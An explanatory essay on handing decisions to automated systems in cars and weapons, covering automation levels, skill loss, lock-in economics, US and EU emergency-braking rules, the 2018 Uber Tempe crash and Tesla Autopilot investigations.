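# Algorithms in place of human judgment in cars and weapons, and the difficulty of taking decisions back

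## Handing a decision to a machine, and what taking it back costs

Software in cars and weapons now makes decisions that people used to make. A car can brake for a pedestrian before its driver reacts, hold its lane on a motorway, or carry a passenger across a city with nobody at the wheel. Armed forces use software that sorts sensor data and proposes targets, and some weapons can pick a target and fire without a further order. Delegation means letting a machine make such a decision, either outright or in practice, with a person formally approving it. Reversal means taking the decision back from the machine.

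Delegating decisions to machines can be beneficial, because machines react faster than people and do not get tired. But it can be hard to reverse, even when everybody agrees that it went wrong. The people who once did the work may have moved on, and the equipment may no longer have controls for them. Economists use the term "lock-in" when leaving a technology is so expensive or difficult that users stay with it even if they would not choose it afresh.

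### From informing to acting alone

A machine can inform a person, recommend an action, act unless someone stops it, or act alone. As a car closes on a stopped lorry, for example, its system might display the distance, sound a warning to brake, start braking but let the driver cancel, or brake whatever the driver does. If the driver does nothing, the car hits the lorry in the first two cases. In the third, the car brakes, and the driver has in effect agreed to that by not cancelling.

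The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, divides the same range into ten levels. At the lowest level, the system gives no help. At the next three, it offers a full set of options, a short list, or a single suggestion. At the fifth, it acts once the user approves, and at the sixth, it gives the user a limited time to veto the action. At the top four, it acts without waiting for the user. It reports afterwards at the seventh level, only on request at the eighth, and only when its own rules call for it at the ninth. At the tenth, it runs with no human involvement.

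The same standard advises designers to automate no further than the single suggestion when a task carries much uncertainty and risk. Often this is impractical because the decision must be made before a person could read and approve a suggestion. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, noted that many countries already had defences programmed to respond automatically to incoming munitions.

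Even when a machine only makes a suggestion, a person may not be the one who really decides. People tend to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. A US Army project officer writing for the Modern War Institute also warned that faster decision cycles leave commanders less time to understand the machine's logic.

Designers can also delegate the parts of a single decision separately. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. Three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, divided military decisions similarly. They would let algorithms list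 the alternatives and possible results, and estimate how likely each result is. Commanders would keep the last step, deciding how much each result is worth.

In their example, a commander gives 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to losing a fighter jet. Sinking one carrier without loss scores 1,000, and so does sinking two carriers and losing two jets. A commander who strongly prefers one of these outcomes has set the points wrongly. The officers add that commanders can set the values in advance so that the system runs at machine speed. A person is still responsible for the values, but makes only a general decision and never sees the particular case.

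### Driving levels and the military loop

Engineers and soldiers describe these arrangements in different words. The usual scale for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard first issued in 2014. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a chart of the SAE levels, sets out what each one requires of the person in the driver's seat. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both. These two levels are driver assistance, so the person is still driving and must supervise constantly. Automated driving begins at Level 3, for instance in a system that takes over in traffic jams. The person may stop driving but must take the wheel when the car requests it. A Level 4 car, such as a local driverless taxi, never makes that request but works only under set conditions. A Level 5 car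 would work everywhere.

Military writers instead describe human control in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop watches and can stop the machine. When people are out of the loop, no one can intervene in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. A "fire and forget" missile counts as in the loop because an operator selects the target, even though the missile then guides itself there. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

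| What the machine does | On the road | In armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or recommends | Level 0 warnings, such as a blind-spot alert | Decision-support system, which proposes targets or plans |
| Acts after approval | No SAE level | In the loop |
| Acts while a person watches | Levels 1 and 2 | On the loop |
| Acts, with a person on call | Level 3 | No settled term |
| Acts alone | Levels 4 and 5 | Out of the loop |

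SAE levels don't always match how much the driver has delegated to the car. A car with a low level can still make one very important decision entirely on its own. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes without asking the driver, but SAE leaves it outside its levels because it intervenes only for a moment and the driver is still driving. The PAVE chart lists it under Level 0.

The two vocabularies also treat inattention differently. Under SAE International's definitions, the system's design determines a person's role, so a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was so limited that the person was on the loop in name only. SAE's definitions establish who is responsible, but not whether that person could have done anything. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, raised this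 problem at a forum recorded in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018). He used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the supervising driver on a dull road, who cannot realistically stay attentive but still takes the blame for the crash.

### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervision is so hard. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable try to remove him by automating whatever they can, which leaves him with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those are often the hard ones, and he now gets the least practice at them.

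Operators lose manual skill first, especially the judgment of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. He takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. He also lacks a picture of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up, but an operator called in by an alarm has no such time.

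Monitoring the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. If managers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

She recommended that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. She also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills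 of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and took no measurements of her own, but it has lasted well. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation*, a retrospective that borrows her title, credited her with foreseeing concerns that later led to incidents and accidents, and judged them still unresolved. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, took her irony to mean a solution that makes the problem worse. They also applied the idea to training and procedures, which are among the usual remedies.

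### Three kinds of reversal, and when one pays

The fullest reversal returns the decision to a person. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual. A milder reversal limits what the machine may decide, for instance by restricting an automated car to certain roads or by letting a system suggest actions but not take them. The mildest reversal changes only the machine's supplier. On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using all technology from the AI company Anthropic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The order covered only one company's products, and replacing them with a competitor's would not return any decision to a person.

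Any of these reversals has a price. Part of it is the switching cost: the money, time and lost output that a change from one arrangement to another requires. It helps to count separately the losses while the change is under way, when the old arrangement has stopped and the new one does not yet run well. A reversal pays only if

yearly gain × years the gain lasts > switching cost + losses during the change.

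Suppose a port lets software drive its yard trucks and comes to regret it. Going back to human drivers would save $2 million a year in damage and stoppages. Refitting the cabs and training drivers would cost $5 million, and slower work during the changeover would cost another $1.5 million. If the trucks have four years of service left, the port should switch back, because it would save $8 million for $6.5 million. If it waits a year, it would save only $6 million, less than the cost of switching. If the experienced drivers have also left town by then and training costs $2 million more, the total rises to $8.5 million, which is more than even four years of savings.

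Taking back some decisions can pay off even when taking back all of them would not. If people took back only the decisions at crossings where trucks meet pedestrians, the port would gain $1.2 million a year at a total cost of $1.3 million, and would break even in about thirteen months.

The sum is crude, because money saved later is worth less than money spent now. Some gains are also hard to price, such as fewer deaths, or the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want people to keep over weapons. But the sum helps avoid the common mistake of treating every old arrangement as a trap. In their 1995 paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that a firm sensibly keeps an inferior machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a better one.

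### Four sources of lock-in

Switching costs are the most familiar source. The port with three years left on its trucks stays with software it would not buy again.

Taking a decision back also becomes harder as human skill fades. In Bainbridge's example, a veteran operator who has spent years watching the plant run can no longer steady it by hand. Retraining adds to the switching cost, and operators' clumsy first months back in control add to the losses during the change.

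People also design equipment and write laws around a machine. A driverless taxi, for example, may have no steering wheel or pedals. Railways are the classic case. The economic-history article *Path Dependence* notes that a track gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting lines adopt it.

The last source of difficulty is rivals who will not reverse course. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior US defence officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A reversal that would benefit each side if both made it can leave one side worse off each year if it acts alone, and lower switching costs cannot then make the reversal worthwhile.

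### Arthur's model of increasing returns

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) showed how sensible choices by separate users can add up to lock-in. He studied technologies with increasing returns, which become more valuable as more people adopt them, because the experience gained from using them leads to improvements. His simplest example is driving on one side of the road. Once enough drivers keep to the left, everyone else is better off doing the same, even if the right would have been better at the start.

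Suppose one technology is worth 10 to a user and a better one is worth 12, and each is worth 1 more for every earlier adopter. After five people have adopted the first and nobody has adopted the second, a newcomer gets 10 + 5 = 15 from the first and only 12 from the second. The newcomer chooses the first, which makes it worth 16 to the next person. After ten adopters it is worth 20, while the better technology is still worth 12. A permanent subsidy of 2 for users of the better technology would raise its value only to 14, which is too little to change any of these choices.

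The five early adopters' choice needs explaining, since identical users would all have started with the better technology. Arthur explained it by assuming two types of user who arrive in random order. Suppose some people value the first technology at 14 instead of 10, and three of them happen to come first. The fourth person, an ordinary user, now gets 13 from the first technology and 12 from the second, so chooses the first. If the two types are equally common, the lead rises and falls like a run of coin tosses until one technology is three adopters ahead, which takes nine adopters on average. Everybody after that chooses the leader. Because the order of arrival is random, an observer who knows every preference still cannot predict which technology will win.

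Arthur thought another route was more common in practice. A technology suits the conditions of its day, people and machinery adapt to it, and then conditions change. He gave the programming language FORTRAN as an example. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the version economists usually cite, Arthur (1989) added that expectations can make matters worse, because people also choose based on what they think others will choose.

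A late switch can help only if the extra points come from compatibility between users, and only if the users coordinate it. In that case each user gains from all the others, so six users on the first technology get 15 points each and would get 17 each by moving together, while anyone who moved alone would drop to 12. If the extra points instead reflect experience with the first technology, that experience does not carry over, and every later user who starts on the second gets 3 points less than by staying with the first. Six users who had all started on the second would have received 87 points in total instead of 75, but switching now cannot recover that loss.

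### The objection of Liebowitz and Margolis

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that much apparent lock-in is only the better product winning. They separated three situations that people tend to lump together as lock-in. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, people regret the choice later but could not have known better when they made it. In the third, people fail to take a better, feasible option that someone knew about and that was worth more than the cost of changing. Liebowitz and Margolis called this third kind of error remediable and found no convincing documented case of a market that sustained one.

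Their main example was the contest between two home-video formats. Sony's Betamax reached the market in 1975 and had the United States almost to itself for nearly two years, so on Arthur's account it should have been hard to dislodge. Its rival, VHS, used a larger cassette and recorded for longer, four hours against two when it went on sale in America in 1977. Picture quality was about equal in published tests, despite Betamax's reputation for being better. Buyers preferred VHS despite Betamax's early lead. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

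They also explained how markets can escape the outcome Arthur calculated. Whoever owns the better technology can pay early users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. In the example above, paying three successive newcomers just over 3, 2 and 1, and a fourth a token sum, would lead everyone after them to choose the second technology without payment. This reply is strong where someone owns the alternative and can profit from its spread, but much weaker for a traffic law or an arms race, where nobody can collect from the later users.

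Market share doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because the leader attracts newcomers under both. A better test is to compare the technologies at equal use, with the same time, money and training invested in each. In the numerical example, that comparison gives 10 against 12, which reveals the trap. Records from the time of the choice can also show whether anyone knew of the better option and could have had it. The strongest sign of lock-in would be that nobody makes a reversal even though it clearly passes the cost test, including the expense of organising it. Liebowitz and Margolis warned against claiming that a neglected technology would have proved better if people had developed it, because no evidence could refute such a claim.

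For delegated decisions, part of the comparison is possible because people can start practicing again. If a machine outperforms drivers or operators who have spent years only watching, some of the difference may be due to the skill they have lost. A fair trial would compare the machine with people who still do the job every day.

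## Automatic braking: the law requires the car to act for the driver

Drivers stay in practice by braking for themselves every day, so comparing them with automatic emergency braking is reasonably fair. The system decides only whether to brake hard for something ahead, and only when the driver has almost no time left to act. The European Union already requires such systems on new cars. A US rule will require better systems than most cars now have, starting in 2029 unless the government moves the deadline.

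### From option to requirement

An older system, electronic stability control, set the precedent for requiring automatic braking. It compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. Carmakers introduced it in the 1990s on expensive models. At first, the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), only included it in its safety ratings, and about 70 percent of vehicles had it in that period, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the text of the 2024 rule on emergency braking. It then became compulsory on all new light vehicles in the United States from September 2011, and on all new cars in the EU from November 2014.

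Emergency braking followed the same route. NHTSA began testing it in 2010 and later added it to the ratings. In 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the US market promised to fit it to nearly all their light vehicles. They set themselves an easy test. A system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two trials, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The carmakers kept the promise, and the last of them met the target for heavy pickups and vans in 2026.

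But the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph, which the promise did not cover. In November 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to write a binding standard. The EU moved sooner, requiring all new cars to brake automatically for other vehicles from July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists from July 2026.

### How the car brakes

Sensors, usually cameras and radar, measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to collision. A car doing 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, is 2.2 seconds away from a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead. When the time gets too short, the car sounds an alarm and lights a warning. It then brakes if the driver does nothing, or brakes harder if the driver is braking too gently.

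The machine's advantage is almost entirely in how soon it starts. The distance needed to stop is

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

At 100 km/h, with hard braking of 8 m/s², the braking distance is 48 metres whether the driver or the system brakes. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels 42 metres before braking, and so needs about 90 metres to stop. A system that reacts in 0.3 seconds travels 8 metres before braking and needs about 57. If an obstacle is 60 metres ahead, the system stops the car 3 metres short of it. The driver has 18 metres left to brake in and hits the obstacle at about 79 km/h, with more than 60 percent of the car's original kinetic energy.

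A warning would not save this driver, because to help it would have to sound 90 metres from the obstacle, more than three seconds before impact, when a collision is often still far from certain.

The driver can usually cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator hard or steering away. UN Regulation 152, the technical standard that carmakers follow in Europe, requires some way of interrupting it. The driver can cut mistaken braking short, but may not react in time to prevent a large loss of speed. If a car at 100 km/h brakes at full force for no reason, it will already have slowed to 57 km/h by the time a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond can intervene. In military terms, the driver is "on the loop", supervising a system that acts without waiting for approval.

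### The American rule and the fight over it

NHTSA issued its standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024 for new cars, vans and pickups of up to 10,000 pounds. (The government's July 2026 agenda still listed a requirement for heavy trucks as a proposal, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging*.) The system must work at speeds from 10 to 145 km/h when the obstacle is a vehicle, and from 10 to 73 km/h when it is a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, some in darkness, the car must not touch the target. Carmakers may not install a control whose only purpose is to switch the system off, except for certain police uses.

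NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. The cost is low because most vehicles need only better software, and 5 percent need an extra radar. NHTSA's baseline was the average performance of cars that already had emergency braking, so the estimate covers the gain from improving these systems and excludes any benefit from first letting the car brake for the driver.

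The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, as did Toyota, Volkswagen and the small manufacturer Glickenhaus. They wanted it to allow, among other things, contact at up to 10 km/h, several attempts at each test and an off switch. NHTSA refused all three in its November reply, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which has the same title as the rule. It calculated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries and one more death a year. NHTSA did agree to correct the distances in a test where a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, because the permitted variations in position could leave a narrow car only 0.15 seconds to react.

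NHTSA and the Alliance disagreed most about whether cars could pass by 2029. The best car in NHTSA's 2023 tests hit the vehicle ahead in only a few runs, at about 5 km/h or less. The Alliance replied that one car passing some of the time proved little about the whole market. NHTSA pointed to rapid progress. In IIHS tests at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided the target every time rose from 10 to 56 percent between the 2023 and 2024 model years.

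The Alliance's president called the November reply "a disastrous decision", and on January 17, 2025 the group challenged the rule in a federal appeals court. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's account of the dispute, that the court paused the case that February so the new administration could review the rule. The Trump administration had also frozen recent regulations when it took office. The freeze delayed the November corrections (NHTSA, 2025) but did not change the 2029 deadline.

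On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's administrator said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models found that they still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The carmakers' doubts, at least about timing, look better founded than they did in 2024. Despite the headline, the extension is only a proposal, so the 2029 deadline still stands as of early December 2026.

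If NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives saved a year is right, the two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths, though fewer if carmakers improve their systems early. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement in which the group found the delay especially puzzling because the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

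### What the crash records show

The best evidence comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data and the non-profit MITRE analyses it. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. Vehicles with emergency braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49 percent less often than vehicles without it. The systems are also getting better, with the reduction rising from 46 percent for model years 2015–2017 to 52 percent for 2021–2023.

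The analysts measured how much each group of vehicles was on the road in traffic by how often it was hit from behind, rather than by miles driven. If cars without the system hit others 100 times for every 100 times they are hit, and cars with it hit others 51 times for every 100, the reduction is 49 percent. The analysts also adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

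This method could overstate the benefit of emergency braking. A car that brakes suddenly may get hit from behind more often, which would make its record of hitting others look better by comparison. But the effect would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If the system made cars 5 percent more likely to be hit, the true reduction would still be about 47 percent. An IIHS study of pickups avoided the problem by counting crashes per registered vehicle. It found 43 percent fewer rear-end crashes in 25 states from 2017 to 2020, according to F&I and Showroom's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*.

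A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), looked at how badly people were hurt.

| Crash type | Reduction with emergency braking |
|---|---|
| All front-to-rear crashes | 49.1% |
| Front-to-rear, moderate injury or worse | 55.3% |
| Front-to-rear, serious injury or death | 41.8% |
| Single vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar, any injury | 8.5% |

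The last figure is disappointingly far below the 25 to 27 percent that IIHS estimated for pedestrian crashes in 2022. It also helps explain why the US rule requires tests with pedestrians in the dark, where 77 percent of pedestrian deaths occur.

Every vehicle with emergency braking in the PARTS data also had the collision warning, so the study cannot separate the benefit of the car's braking from that of alerting the driver. Its results for lane systems hint that the car's own action matters more than the warning. Vehicles that only warned drivers when they drifted out of lane ran off the road about as often as vehicles without the warning, while those that also steered back had 5.3 percent fewer such crashes. Steering is a different task, but the stopping distances suggest the same is true of braking, because a late warning leaves the driver too little time to act.

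### Braking for no reason

Emergency braking sometimes stops a car for an obstacle that is not there or not in its path. A driver following at 100 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes just as hard needs a gap of about 42 metres to avoid a collision.

Carmakers argued that the US rule would make such errors more common. To stop in time, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² must start braking at least 0.9 seconds before it would hit something at 50 km/h, and 1.7 seconds before at 100 km/h. In the extra time the car ahead may turn off or a pedestrian may step back, so the software has to act on a less certain prediction. The logic is sound, but the carmakers gave no figures for how many more errors they expected.

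NHTSA had none either. It assumed that the rate would stay the same, and argued that benefits of 17 to 21 times the costs left plenty of room for error. The rule includes two tests for false braking, one with a steel plate in the road and one with a gap between parked cars. NHTSA acknowledged that these do not cover every situation and relied on its power to investigate defects for the rest.

Carmakers have recalled cars for false braking, and NHTSA has opened several investigations. In 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update caused false warnings and unexpected braking, and it fixed them with another update. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after drivers complained of sudden braking. The Alliance objected that recalls are an unfair way to handle a side effect of the government's standard. NHTSA answered that false braking is a fault in a particular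 design, and that the standard does not require that design. Nobody has published a reliable rate of false braking, and in November 2026 NHTSA asked the public for data on it and its dangers.

### What repeal would take

NHTSA can change the speeds, tests and deadline, but it cannot drop the requirement, because Congress ordered it. If the court struck down the 2024 rule, the agency would have to write another. Repealing the requirement would take a new act of Congress, and even that would have little effect on how many cars have emergency braking. Carmakers put it in almost every new US car before any federal rule required it, and millions of cars already have it.

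Hardly anyone asks for repeal, because drivers would be worse off. They would avoid some false braking but have far more rear-end crashes, so the yearly gain in the reversal sum is negative, and repeal would not be worthwhile even if it were free and instant. By that test, emergency braking is not a case of lock-in, since buyers would choose it again. Lost skill would not be much of an obstacle to repeal either, because drivers still use the brake pedal on every trip. However, Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a proposal to let highly automated cars do without one.

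The current dispute is over a much smaller reversal, an off switch. Carmakers wanted one for racetracks, off-road driving and parades, where cars and people move close together. A switch can also remove protection where it is needed, as when Uber disabled Volvo's braking system in its test car. Volkswagen submitted data on more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where UN Regulation 152 allows a switch. Drivers had turned the system off on less than 0.005 percent of 12 million trips, or fewer than 600. That number is low partly because the system turns back on each time the car starts. Still, drivers who found it intolerable could have switched it off every day, and only 0.2 percent of the cars had a driver who did so more than ten times. NHTSA replied that American roads and habits differ from European ones, and kept its ban on the switch.

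## Drivers who supervise: Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot

Automatic braking leaves the driving to a person and steps in for a moment. In other systems, the software drives while a person watches the road and steps in when the software makes a mistake. The person can take back control at once by turning the wheel or pressing the brake, but first has to notice that something is wrong. Bainbridge had argued that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. Uber tried this arrangement with paid staff, and Tesla sells it to the public.

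### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents. Uber was aiming for Level 4 automation on mapped routes, but during testing the operator had to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake.

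| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
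| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software kept losing track of where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore registered a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of objects that were standing still or following a lane. The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to expect them.

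Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried about false alarms, which also trouble makers of automatic brakes. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. The software did not alert her when the pause began.

At that point the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Police tests showed that this Volvo could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road and stop in about 21 metres, so full braking at once might just have saved her. But Uber had capped the software's braking at 7 m/s², which would stop the car in 27 metres. The software could not avoid the crash within that limit, and in such cases Uber's design did not let it brake hard just to make the crash less severe. Braking at the cap would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph if it had taken effect instantly. With a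 second limit, on how quickly the braking could build up, the impact speed would have been about 30 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's engineers switched it off whenever their software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it overstates the system's performance, but a British test centre that re-enacted the crash with a dummy also found that the standard car either avoided a collision or slowed sharply.

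Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Records showed her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and the cabin camera showed her looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to brake.

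That seems a fair estimate, but it applies to someone who was alert at the right moment. Vasquez had already completed the route 73 times in automated mode. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had removed the second employee from each car so that it could run more cars. Uber had cameras to check on the remaining operator but seldom reviewed the video. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had reason to know that some were not watching the road.

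### The moral crumple zone

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Billeaud (2023), in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. Her lawyers said she had been reading a work messaging program while the show played on another phone beside her. They also argued that a crash became inevitable once Uber left her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to watch the road.

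The phrase "moral crumple zone", which Joichi Ito applied to bored supervising drivers, comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described how blame for an accident can fall on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This need not be deliberate, and Elish thought it most likely after a well-publicised accident, when people look for a cause before investigators have found one. Within days of the Tempe crash, the city's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges.

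Elish did not think every automated system works this way. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The fault took nearly two years to become public.

Vasquez fits the idea only in part, because she could have stopped the car and, on the NTSB's evidence, was not trying to watch the road. But Uber had designed a job in which somebody was likely to stop watching, and had removed two safeguards, the Volvo's automatic braking and the second employee. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing one, whereas the criminal case left the whole burden on her.

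Uber did take some decisions back. It stopped testing on public roads the next day, and when it resumed nine months later it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two employees in each car again, added a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away, and removed the pause. It also solved the technical problem that had justified switching off the Volvo's emergency braking. Uber changed its radar frequencies, and the braking could stay on. These changes were fairly easy because Uber had a small fleet, no customers in the cars and full control over the cars. In 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer.

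### How Tesla divides the driving

Tesla has millions of drivers and cannot put an employee beside each one. Its basic system, Autopilot, combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The more advanced Full Self-Driving also follows a route, changes lanes, makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Despite its name, it is only Level 2 driver assistance, and Tesla sells it to car owners as "supervised".

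The driver can immediately switch off either system by braking. Turning the wheel firmly also switches off Autopilot. Pressing the accelerator is more confusing, because it overrides the cruise control, including its braking, while Autosteer may keep steering. Tesla at first checked that drivers were paying attention by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. A hand on the wheel shows little about where the driver is looking or what they are thinking about, and Tesla later added a camera in the cabin.

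In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation after several Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. Such crashes continued, and in February 2023 a Model S on Autopilot, travelling at about 70 mph, hit a fire engine parked across a California motorway, killing the Tesla's driver.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. Most of the others involved cars leaving the road, either in slippery conditions or after the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer. In 59 of the 109 crashes with records detailed enough to judge the timing, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before the impact.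 The agency counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part.

These figures describe how the crashes happened, but they do not show how often crashes happen or how often Autopilot or its driver avoided one. Still, five seconds is more than Vasquez would have needed, and NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that Tesla let them use almost anywhere.

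### The recall of two million cars

Tesla had already recalled just over two million cars in December 2023, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to send out a software update that made the warnings more prominent and added checks when a driver turned on Autosteer, especially away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would temporarily lose Autosteer.

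In April 2024, NHTSA closed the first investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. The agency also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily undo it.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that gives reason to doubt that warnings are enough. On a test track, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes. The car ahead then swerved away to reveal an obstacle that the automation would not avoid, either a stationary vehicle or a large rubbish bag. The researchers had told participants about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking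 straight at it, apparently because they had come to expect the car to avoid it.

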